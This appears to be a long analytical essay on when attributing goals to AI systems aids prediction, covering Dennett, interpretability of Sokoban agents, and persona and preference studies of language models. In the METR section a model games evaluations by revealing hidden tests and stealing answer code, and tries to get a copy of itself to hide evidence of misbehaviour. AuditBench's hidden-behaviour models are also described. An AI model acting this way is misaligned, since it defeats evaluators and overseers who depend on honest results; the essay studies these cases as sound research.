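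Attributing goals to a system can stop being worthwhile because its mechanism is simple, its behaviour is too incoherent, or it has left the conditions for which evolution or training prepared it. The signs and the best response differ from case to case.

When a mechanism is simple, predicting from it takes hardly more effort than predicting from goals, so even a tiny gain in accuracy justifies switching to the mechanical prediction. Such a system can be recognized because someone can say in a sentence or two what it will do, and mentioning a goal adds nothing to that description. The light switch is the clearest example. Attributing a goal also often leads us to predict more than the system achieves, as with Flint's ball, which stops at the first barrier.

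When an agent behaves incoherently, predictions from its goals are inaccurate everywhere. Dennett tells of a man who telephoned a biologist from a bar to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds. When the biologist told him they weren't, the man said "Damn!" We would need an elaborate explanation before we accepted that he really believed rabbits were birds. Needing one such explanation does little harm, because we can still predict most of what the man will do, including whether he will pay up. But if every new action needs its own explanation, attributing beliefs and goals to him only lets us explain his actions after they happen, and no longer helps us predict them.

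Dennett compared a system with no definite beliefs or goals to a partly melted audio amplifier, whose wiring can't be diagrammed because it no longer has a definite circuit. People who deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs are milder cases. The warning signs are that two contradictory attributions have equally good support, trivial changes reverse the system's choices, or a simple count of its past actions predicts its behavior better than its supposed goals do.

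When an agent's behaviour is incoherent, studying the mechanism behind it isn't always the best response. A nurse may predict a delirious patient's behaviour fairly well from the time of day and the last dose of a drug, without a theory of the brain or of what the patient wants. Sometimes no available method does better than guessing, and then the forecaster should guess rather than build a model, and prepare for several outcomes.

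It is harder to notice when a system is outside its usual conditions, because its behaviour can still look purposeful. The CoinRun agent got past obstacles as skilfully as ever while ignoring the coin. Its behaviour gave little warning, so an observer would have had to compare the new levels with the training levels and notice that the coin was no longer in the same place.

Suppose that in new conditions the intentional stance's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, while the mechanical model remains 99% accurate. If nothing else changes, the break-even value falls from 544 to about 126. But the mechanical model also has to keep working in the new conditions. A plan of an alarm clock's gears won't predict what the clock does when it is full of liquid helium, so a forecaster who drops the intentional stance may have to skip the design stance and use physics. A design-stance model is safer than a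 goal attribution only if the parts still work as designed in the new conditions.

### Churchland's bet

In 1979 Paul Churchland called everyday talk of beliefs and desires "a marvelous intellectual achievement" and held that no theory had yet surpassed its overall power. But he thought that, even for people, neuroscience would find a pattern so clearly superior that everyone would abandon the old one, except perhaps in daily life. Dennett called this a hunch, and noted that nobody stops believing in tables and chairs because physics describes them in more detail. He allowed that a better general method might exist.

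History gives Churchland some support. Shoham notes that as knowledge grew, scientists replaced theological explanations with mathematical ones. Children make a similar change. According to the psychologist Jean Piaget, children between about four and six may claim that clouds move because they follow us around, and they later give up such explanations. They lose little by doing so, because attributing desires to clouds predicts so little.

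Complicated machines are better evidence about people, and they support Dennett's view. Their engineers fully understand the mechanism, yet Dennett observed that even the cleverest found it practically impossible to keep a clear picture of a time-sharing system or a remote-controlled space probe without describing it as asking, trying or wanting. People might likewise keep attributing goals to each other even with a complete neuroscience.

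Churchland could still be right about parts of human behaviour. An anaesthetist uses the drug and the dose, not the patient's wishes, to predict when the patient will lose consciousness. Neuroscience can take over more such cases without replacing belief talk elsewhere. Thirty-five years after Dennett offered his bet, people still don't use brain scans to predict whether a guest will come to dinner. The strongest new rival to belief talk in psychology experiments is Centaur, a model that learned to predict people's choices from records of other people's choices. Belief talk has therefore lost some ground, but to a model that used no brain measurements rather than to the neuroscience Churchland backed.

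### Reading a plan inside a network

Researchers can test Churchland's idea more fairly on an artificial neural network than on a brain, because they can read every number inside the network, change any of them and run it again. Several teams have tried this with networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and planning ahead helps.

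Knowing that a player wants the boxes on the targets is not enough to predict which box will go to which target, or by what route. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how much seeing an agent's internal workings improves such predictions. They trained a separate network to predict an agent's next five moves, counting a prediction as correct only if all five were right. One of the agents, MuZero, explicitly searches through possible continuations before each move. Given only the board and MuZero's current move, the predictor was right 40% of the time. When it was also given the continuation that MuZero had explored most, it was right 87% of the time. If errors on the five moves were independent, accuracy per move would rise from about 83% to about 97%.

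Other agents in the study did no explicit search, and access to their internal activity improved the predictions only moderately. It didn't help at all with predicting whether an agent would step on a certain blue square within five moves. Chung and colleagues suggest that the agents may not have kept track of the square because it had no effect on their reward. This is a serious limitation for predicting side effects, since an agent may do damage by ignoring something its internal activity doesn't represent.

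The best predictions came from running a copy of the agent in a learned model of the game. Dennett's warning about the amount of calculation required applies much less here, because a program can easily be copied and a person can't. The hard part is modelling the world around the agent. When Chung and colleagues made the model of the game less accurate, move predictions from the simulation generally worsened more than those from explicit plans.

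Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in a Sokoban agent that nobody had programmed to search. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's activity at each square of the board whether the agent would later step onto the square and from which side, and whether it would push a box off the square and in which direction. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. The decoded directions usually formed routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had extra time to compute.

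They then tested whether the agent used these plans. In levels built with a short route and a long one, they altered the network's activity to represent the long route. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered, and pushed a box along it in 56% to 81%. Random changes of similar size worked much less often, in 28% to 34% of cases for the agent's own route and 4% to 32% for the box. This is good evidence that the probes had found something that guides behaviour.

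A forecaster with these probes can predict details that the goal leaves open. But Bush and colleagues also saw the agent change its plan, for example by sending a box to a different target, so a plan decoded early may not be the one it carries out. The probes also show what Dennett meant by a loss of portability. The researchers had to guess which features of Sokoban the agent would plan with, then train the probes on 3,000 games played by that one agent, whereas the goal of getting boxes onto targets applies to every competent player, including people.

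Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further with another network of the same design, inspecting all 96 channels in its hidden layers. Each channel is a grid of numbers laid over the board. In many, a high number at a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. When they erased the stored contents of the 59 channels that held plans, the share of puzzles the network solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. They also tried to change the agent's move by altering channels according to their labels. This worked 99.7% of the time for the channels that hold the next move and 86.3% for those that hold the paths of boxes, but only 53.2% for those that hold the agent's own path, which matter only when it isn't pushing a box. They found no clear meaning for 21 channels.

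The network builds a plan by extending paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, extending them more strongly in a straight line than around a turn. A forecaster who knows this can expect it to take the straighter of two equally short routes, although either would serve the goal.

The study also includes a case outside the training conditions. The network had trained only on boards ten squares wide, and longer paths tended to fade before it could complete them. Taufeeque and colleagues made the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, and the network then solved a level forty squares wide. Someone who knew only the network's goal would have had no reason to expect trouble with long paths and would not have known how to fix it. This was only one level, but understanding the mechanism is most useful in cases like this.

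Language models are much larger, and researchers can't yet interpret them as well. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B on grids where it had to reach a goal square. It moved along a shortest route 97% of the time on grids seven squares wide and 79% of the time on grids fifteen squares wide. In open grids every move was right, but in the most maze-like ones only 67% were. A decoder that read the model's internal activity predicted its next move 66% of the time and all of its next five moves 7% of the time, compared with 25% and 0.1% for guessing.

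The goal scores much higher than the decoder, but the two were scored by different standards. A move counts in the goal's favour if it lies on any shortest route, and an open grid often has two such moves, so a forecaster who had to name one would be right only about half the time. The decoder had to name the exact move, without seeing the grid. The figures do show that the goal is a good predictor of progress and takes almost no effort to use, while the decoder had to be trained on 3,000 recorded attempts and its predictions of the plan still failed within a few moves.

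Internal activity was more helpful for understanding mistakes. Arghal and colleagues decoded from it a rough map of where the model represented itself and the goal. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if this map had been accurate. Some of these matches must be luck, since there are only four possible moves, but they suggest the model often pursued the right goal with a wrong idea of where things were. This is an intentional explanation that uses internal evidence to identify the beliefs. Overall, though, the decoded map was a slightly worse guide to the model's moves than the real grid, at about 83% against 87%.

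The stated goal also didn't account for a habit that the researchers could discover by watching the model, without examining the network inside it. When they put a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games.

Testing from outside also did better in a larger comparison. *AuditBench* (2026), by Arthur Conmy and colleagues, reports on 56 language models that researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours and, in some cases, to refuse to confess them. An AI investigator tried to discover the behaviours with different sets of tools. Tools that read a model's internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only questioned the model and studied its answers. The most effective ones used other models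 to write a wide variety of questions. Some tools that worked well by themselves did little to help the investigator.

Finding a hidden behaviour is a different task from predicting the next move, and methods that examine a network's internals may improve quickly. For now, they give better predictions than attributing a goal mainly in small, closely studied networks, and mainly about which route the network will take. None of these studies tested whether examining a network's internals predicts its eventual success better than knowing its goal and past success rate, which is the comparison most needed by someone deciding whether to rely on a system.

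## Attributing goals to language models and AI agents

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to find a cheap flight, and it searches several websites and suggests one. We naturally say it tried to find a cheap flight, but it is harder to say what did the trying. It could be the network, which takes a text and gives a probability for each word or part of a word that might come next. It could be the character the network portrays, a polite assistant with a name. Or it could be the agent, a program that engineers built around the network to pass the network's output to search engines and other tools, add their results to the text and run the network again.

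A forecaster has to choose whether to attribute goals to the network, the character or the agent, because these change at different times. The network stays the same until its makers retrain it, but a single sentence in the prompt, the text the network continues, can replace the character. Engineers can give the agent a new tool without changing the network.

### The salesman in the conversation

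Suppose a user tells a chatbot to play a pushy car salesman, and it begins urging the user to buy a car. We can predict its next few replies well by assuming that it wants to sell the car, but that assumption won't help us predict what it will write to a different user tomorrow.

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, and two co-authors started much of the present debate with *Role play with large language models* (2023). They proposed that a chatbot plays a part, so we can talk about what the character wants without claiming that the network wants anything. They also thought the network often hasn't settled on one character. In their example, a chatbot playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object. If the user regenerates its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. In a later paper,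 Shanahan considers agents that role-play "a whole distribution of characters" at once. On this view, a forecaster should allow for many possible characters early in a conversation and fewer as the text rules them out.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give more weight to training in *The Persona Selection Model*, written for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. On their account, a network learns to simulate many characters while training on a vast amount of text. Further training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant, so a user is in effect talking to that character. They recommend reasoning about the Assistant's psychology much as we would about a person's.

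This would explain an odd result described in *Anthropic Proposes Persona Selection Model to Explain AI Assistant Behavior* (2026). Training a model on harmful code can make it behave maliciously, but not if the prompts in the training data explicitly ask for harmful code. Someone who slips harmful code into a customer's program is probably malicious, while someone who writes it on request may only be doing an exercise. If training selects a character, the same code can select different characters depending on the prompts, so a forecaster who looked only at the code would not predict the difference in behavior.

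The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to language-model systems. A system has a quasi-desire if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with that desire, whether or not it really desires anything. Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity that belongs to one conversation and its memory, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. Different computers may produce successive replies in the same conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares this to an online shopping cart, which a shopper can use as a single thing even though computers around the world maintain it.

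The philosopher Jonathan Birch draws the opposite conclusion from this scattered processing, that nothing with a mind persists through the conversation and that users project the character onto it. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that characters and their minds can be real patterns in Dennett's sense, because attributing beliefs and desires to a character helps predict the conversation. Their reply is more useful to a forecaster, whether or not the character has a mind in any fuller sense, because a pattern can be predictable even when its parts keep changing. A glider in the Game of Life, for example, consists of different cells from one moment to the next, but an observer can still predict where it will go.

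Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take an interpretationist approach in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, on which ChatGPT wants whatever the best interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it. If it plays a salesman when asked and stops when asked, an interpreter can attribute to it one lasting desire to do what users ask, and treat selling as a means. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, divides its title question into whether the model has internal representations and whether it has dispositions to act. A forecaster depends mainly on the dispositions, because a network could represent the world in great detail and still respond erratically.

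None of these accounts comes with a list of forecasts, but they suggest different expectations about what happens when the prompt assigns a new role:

| Account | What has the goal | What to expect from a new role |
|---|---|---|
| Role play | Any character that fits the text so far | New goals, which vary between attempts until the text narrows them down |
| Persona selection | The Assistant that training brought out | Some of the Assistant's values showing through the role |
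| Conversation threads | A quasi-agent in one conversation | New goals that don't carry over to other conversations |
| Interpretationism | Whatever the best interpretation picks out | New means, if one general desire explains why it takes on roles |

The user could test these expectations by telling the chatbot that the brakes are unsafe, then asking the salesman whether they are safe. A dishonest salesman would lie. If the chatbot drops the role to warn the user, or plays a salesman who is pushy about everything except the brakes, the Assistant's values predict its behavior better than the salesman's do. One conversation would be weak evidence, because another attempt might go differently.

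List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that a goal can be attributed to an agent as a whole even though no single part of it has the goal. He quotes Dennett's description of a person as roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless "micro-robot". List would ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to view the whole system as an agent that acts on beliefs and desires. Many people read Dennett as making agency a matter of how an observer chooses to see things, and List wants to avoid this.

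For most forecasts about work, it is best to attribute the goal to the agent, meaning the network with a particular prompt and particular tools. The same network may fail to book the right flight without access to the airline's website, so a forecaster should check the attribution again when the network, prompt or tools change.

### Failing to use an ability

An agent that doesn't reach its goal may be unable to, or may not use the abilities it has. A low success rate looks the same in both cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate them by defining goal-directedness as how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal it has been given:

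(actual result − result of acting at random) / (result with full use of its abilities − result of acting at random).

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model builds 16.2 cm, and full use of its abilities would give 17 cm. The model gains 1.2 cm over random choices out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.6. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully. Rajcic and Søgaard, who doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, grant that such a method could in theory handle a stone that craves cheese but can't move.

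In one task, models were given three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Everitt and colleagues also asked each model to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated how tall the model's towers would have been if it had estimated every block that accurately and stacked the two with the highest estimates.

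All eight models took significantly fewer measurements when they had to estimate heights as part of a larger task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. If one block is 8 cm high and another 8.5 cm, a model that measures each once will pick the taller about 67% of the time, compared with about 96% if it measures each sixteen times.

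In another task, models had to build two towers of nearly equal height while the program replaced 20% of their actions with random ones and sometimes inserted a Wikipedia passage as a distraction. No model did this perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they carried out their plans as well as they did when building was the only task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when that was their only task, but did no better than the others on the whole task.

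A forecaster who tests a system's abilities one at a time will therefore tend to expect too much of it. She could correct for this if the shortfall were stable, and the results give some evidence that it is. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, though all four involved blocks. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

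The models may also have skipped measurements in pursuit of another goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained them to keep their answers short and finish promptly. Stopping early would then be good evidence of a goal that the experimenters didn't score, rather than of having no goal. The tests took place in March and April 2025, so the models are also old, and they didn't include reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because these kept inventing the program's responses. We can therefore learn little about current systems from the scores, though the same comparison would work on those systems.

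Arghal and colleagues found that the model they tested took detours to pick up useless keys, but it still performed well when they changed the grid without increasing its difficulty, and when it had to reach an intermediate goal first. A forecaster has more reason to extend a goal attribution to a new task about as hard as the old one than to a harder task.

### Preferences that don't motivate

The goals in these experiments came from the prompt. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether models also have preferences of their own. They presented 23 language models with pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and made them choose one from each pair. They varied the order of the two outcomes and repeated the questions, then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, an outcome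 *x* has an average utility μₓ and a spread σₓ, and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns the difference into a probability using the normal, bell-shaped curve. If the averages are equal, the probability is 50%. If *x*'s average is higher by exactly √(σₓ² + σᵧ²), it is 84%.

The utilities fitted larger models' choices better. The chance of a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% in the largest models. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples. The utilities also helped predict answers to some open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

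Some of the preferences were alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such a preference if asked directly. Forecasters therefore need to decide whether to predict what a model will choose or what it will say about its choices.

Later work found that a single ranking misses some of the structure in a model's choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses a stricter test than looking for cycles. If a model chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. A model that chooses A over C only 60% of the time still ranks A first, B second and C third, but it fails this test. Every model failed on every set of questions, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed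 the same.

One ranking with the same kind of random error in every choice can't explain these failures. Mazeika and colleagues' model could accommodate some of them, since it gives each outcome its own spread. But the title claims that several rankings predict better, which we might expect if a network sometimes answers as one character and sometimes as another. This evidence doesn't show that characters are the cause, however.

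Developers also use language models to judge what a person would prefer, and these judgments have a similar problem. If a traveller would pay $200 for one flight and $150 for another, she should be indifferent between the first flight and the second plus $50. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models' judgments about flights, apartments and hotels and found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. An agent that shops for someone may therefore choose differently depending on how its program queries the model about the customer's preferences, even if its goal of pleasing the customer stays the same.

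Even a consistent ranking may affect only the choices used to measure it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first fitted utilities to seven models' choices among policies and among numbers of lives saved from different religions, animal species and countries. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Other language models judged the results without knowing what the sponsor had promised. Zhou and Ackerman made 8,400 such comparisons, and ran similar ones for other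 changes to the prompt:

| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome or a less preferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| An appeal to perform well or no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" or merely "skilled" at the task | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| A harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

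These percentages exclude ties. The preferred outcomes made no clear difference, although the appeal to perform well shows that the models could write better and the judges would notice if they did.

The preferences could still be real in some sense, since a translator who would rather save tigers than toads may translate just as well for a toad charity. A model may also doubt that the sponsor exists. But the models did write worse for harmful causes, so the consequences described in the prompt did affect their writing. Overall, the models seem to behave like a character that follows instructions, takes on the role it is given and is reluctant to do harm, which fits persona selection fairly well. A model's ranking of one country above another doesn't help predict how hard it will work.

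Preferences may matter more where the task itself is a choice. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A forecaster could use a model's preference ranking to predict which charity it will recommend, but should test the ranking separately before using it to predict anything else.

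### Random mistakes and wrong goals

If a model pursues the wrong goal consistently, its mistakes should resemble one another. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask how AI systems will fail as they become more capable. They asked models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into a consistent part (bias²) and a random part (variance), as in the example of the foraging animals. On a multiple-choice question, a model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias, while one that switches between options has variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

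They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were still markedly more incoherent, though about as accurate on average.

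Instructing models to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, so longer reasoning may be a sign of incoherence rather than its cause. Either way, if a system takes unusually long over a question, a forecaster should be less confident that its next attempt will give the same answer.

As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to that point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

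A system can become more predictable even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a large one has 0.05 of each. Variance makes up 25% of the small model's error and 50% of the large model's, but the large model's total error is a quarter of the small model's, and its answers vary less. Averaging ten independent answers would reduce the large model's variance further, to 0.005, or about 9% of its remaining error. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this effect of averaging with o4-mini, but warn that an agent often can't average its actions in the world, because it can't undo them and try again.

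They conclude that when advanced AI fails on complex tasks, the failures are likely to be inconsistent, more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence supports this for tasks like the ones they tested, which had clear right answers and, in their view, no serious mismatch between what the training rewarded and what its designers wanted. They worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve if there were such a mismatch.

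Varied mistakes can also come from a single goal. A student who only wants to leave an exam early will guess, and if she took the exam thirty times, her wrong answers would look random. The measure would class her as incoherent, although anyone who knew her goal could predict when she would hand in her paper. To rule out such a goal in a model, a forecaster would have to measure how well other goals, including finishing quickly, predict its behaviour.

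### Doing the task or satisfying the scorer

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, published an evaluation in which the choice of goal greatly changed the result. METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent program. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

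| How METR counts an attempt to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | METR gives none |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of what the model can do. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range where METR trusts its tests.

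Which figure to use for predicting how often the model will succeed depends on the goal attributed to it. Cheating counts as failure if the goal is to do the task, but as success if the goal is to satisfy the scorer. Both goals lead to the same predictions whenever doing the task is the easiest way to get a good score. Similarly, in CoinRun, the goals of getting the coin and going right led to the same predictions as long as the coin stayed at the end of the level.

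Counting cheating as failure could also underestimate the model's ability, because a model that steals the answer might have been able to work it out. As in Everitt and colleagues' experiments, we can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or just didn't use it. METR judged that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals, but it based this on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. OpenAI also reviewed the post before publication, though METR writes that it did not change its conclusions as a result.

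The rate of cheating depends on more than the network. METR thinks the agent program's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect it. The incidents OpenAI reported also included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. An account that ties each goal to one conversation would miss such a plan, which needs at least two conversations.

If a future model cheated less, it would be hard to tell why. Training might have given it the goal of doing the task properly, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR writes that it could worry more about a model that misbehaved much less, partly because GPT-5.6 Sol already reasoned about the test it was taking. METR again had to choose between motives in its August 2026 report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

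### Forecasts for a working agent

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to add a feature to its website and gives it a set of automatic tests to pass. The manager thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent will try to build a working feature and a 20% chance that it will only try to pass the tests. She expects it to pass them 95% of the time in either case. But she expects the feature to work for customers 90% of the time if the agent tries to build it properly, and only 20% of the time otherwise. She should then expect the tests to pass 95% of the time and the feature to work

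0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% of the time.

These figures are invented, but the gap between them matters. The intentional stance supports the forecast that the tests will pass, because both goals lead to that result. Her forecast of whether customers will have a working feature depends on which goal she attributes, and she can't determine the right one from the tests.

She can be fairly confident that the agent will work on her website and adopt the role and style she asks for. It will probably do better work if she asks for careful work. She has much less basis for predicting which of several designs it will choose, or whether a second attempt at a difficult feature would fail the same way as the first. She should ignore how the underlying model ranks countries or policies when forecasting the quality of its code.

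Her best evidence for the agent's chance of success is its record of completing whole features under similar instructions. Tests of its separate skills will probably make her too optimistic. She also needs a check that the agent can't see or alter, such as asking a few customers to use the new feature. If the agent passes the automatic tests much more often than it satisfies the customers, she should predict what it will do on its next project by asking what its scorer rewards.

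## Forecasting what a superhuman system will achieve

A manager who has an AI agent work on her website can usually predict its next step by judging what a sensible programmer would do. She couldn't do this if the agent were far better at programming than anyone she knew. Dennett noticed this problem in 1971, pointing out that a chess player may miss the move a stronger computer is about to make. But a player who can't predict her opponent's moves may still have good reason to expect to lose. Eliezer Yudkowsky based an argument about superhuman AI on that expectation.

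### Kasparov and Mr G

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what he is predicting when he calls Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, a better chess player than Mr G, an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two men's moves apart. In any position, he would guess that either man will play the best move Yudkowsky himself can see, so he predicts the same moves for both. His predictions differ only for the end of the game, where he gives more probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won. A draw or a loss for Kasparov would be evidence against Yudkowsky's belief that Kasparov is the better player.

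Yudkowsky compares this with being driven to the airport through a strange city, where the passenger can't predict a single turn but expects to arrive. The example of Mrs Gardner's telephone call illustrates much the same point. Yudkowsky adds that the passenger must know that the driver wants him to catch the flight, can plan a journey, and knows the city. The last condition depends on the city as well as the driver, since the same driver might get lost in another city.

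Dennett's procedure therefore needs some changes when the agent is stronger than the forecaster:

| Step | Ordinary agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | List what it ought to know | Suppose that it knows enough for the task |
| Desires | Work out what it ought to want | Do the same |
| Action | Reason out what it should do | Leave this open |
| Result | Infer it from the action | Estimate it from the agent's competence |

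Chess players have a number for competence. If one player's Elo rating is *D* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts the chess program Stockfish's rating at about 3,700 and the human record at 2,882. That gap of 818 points gives Stockfish an expected score of about 99% against a player at the human record. The figure is rough because programs and people earn their ratings separately, mostly by playing among themselves. But anyone can use it to predict the result without understanding the moves.

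### Surprising moves

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge proposed a story about the first human being with artificially enhanced intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, answered, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives an argument for Campbell's verdict. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov, you could play chess equally well by making those moves yourself. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) claims to formally prove a similar impossibility result.

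The argument does not cover every way of predicting. Someone with a copy of Deep Blue could run it and read off the next move, although she would then be using Deep Blue's skill. The argument also fails in very simple games, where people already know the best play. Unpredictability alone is no evidence of superhuman skill, because an agent can be hard to predict without being better than we are. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* allows for an AI that searches for plans where people have trouble following, yet is less competent overall.

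Arbital illustrates the difference between predicting moves and predicting results with an imaginary chess player, RandomBlue. On each turn, you estimate the probability that Deep Blue would make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. You then have the same expectations about each player's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If you could trace every possible game to its end, your forecasts of the moves and the result would have to agree. Nobody can do that, so a forecast of the result can contain knowledge that forecasts of the moves leave out.

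When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should suspect that the move has a strength you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

But this lesson holds only if you are already confident about who is playing. Suppose you are 90% sure that your opponent is a master and otherwise think he moves at random. He makes a move that a master would make 1% of the time and a random player 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, your confidence that he is a master falls to 64%. A second move of the same kind reduces it to about 26%. A forecaster who treats every odd action as a sign of hidden genius can no longer test her belief that the agent is competent.

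### A lower bound

There is one inference about stronger agents that holds in any domain. Suppose a person has a plan that would achieve a goal with probability *q*. If an agent is at least as good as she is at achieving that goal, in the same situation and with the same means, then

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ *q*.

For example, if an accountant has a 90% chance of finding a certain error in a company's books within a day, a system at least as good at finding such errors has at least a 90% chance of finding it in that time, even if it uses a different method. If the system passes over a plan that looks excellent to her, she has probably misjudged the plan or the system's goals.

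The inference is safe because being at least as good at something means, almost by definition, succeeding at least as often. Evidence is needed only to show that the comparison holds in this case, which includes showing that the program and the human have the same means. A program that is better at accounting may still find fewer errors than a human accountant if it can't telephone a supplier and be believed.

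The bound is also uninformative when nobody has a good plan. A casual chess player has no realistic way to beat Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player in history. If she knew only that Stockfish plays better than she does, she could infer that its chance of beating Carlsen is higher than her own, which is close to zero. She expects Stockfish to win because of its rating, which is based on an enormous number of games.

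There is no track record for feats that nobody has attempted. If every way people know of taking control of the world has at most a minute chance of working, an AI that is better at it than all of us could still have only a minute chance. A forecaster who expects the AI to succeed needs to know how much better it is and how hard the task is.

The bound also doesn't limit what the agent might do. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a parable in which gods compete through the species they have made. The god of the apes predicts that his creatures will walk on the Moon. The redwood god objects that he can't see where in its body an ape would make rocket fuel, and that nobody can think their way into orbit. He is ranking the competitors by the strengths that have mattered so far.

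### An easy call

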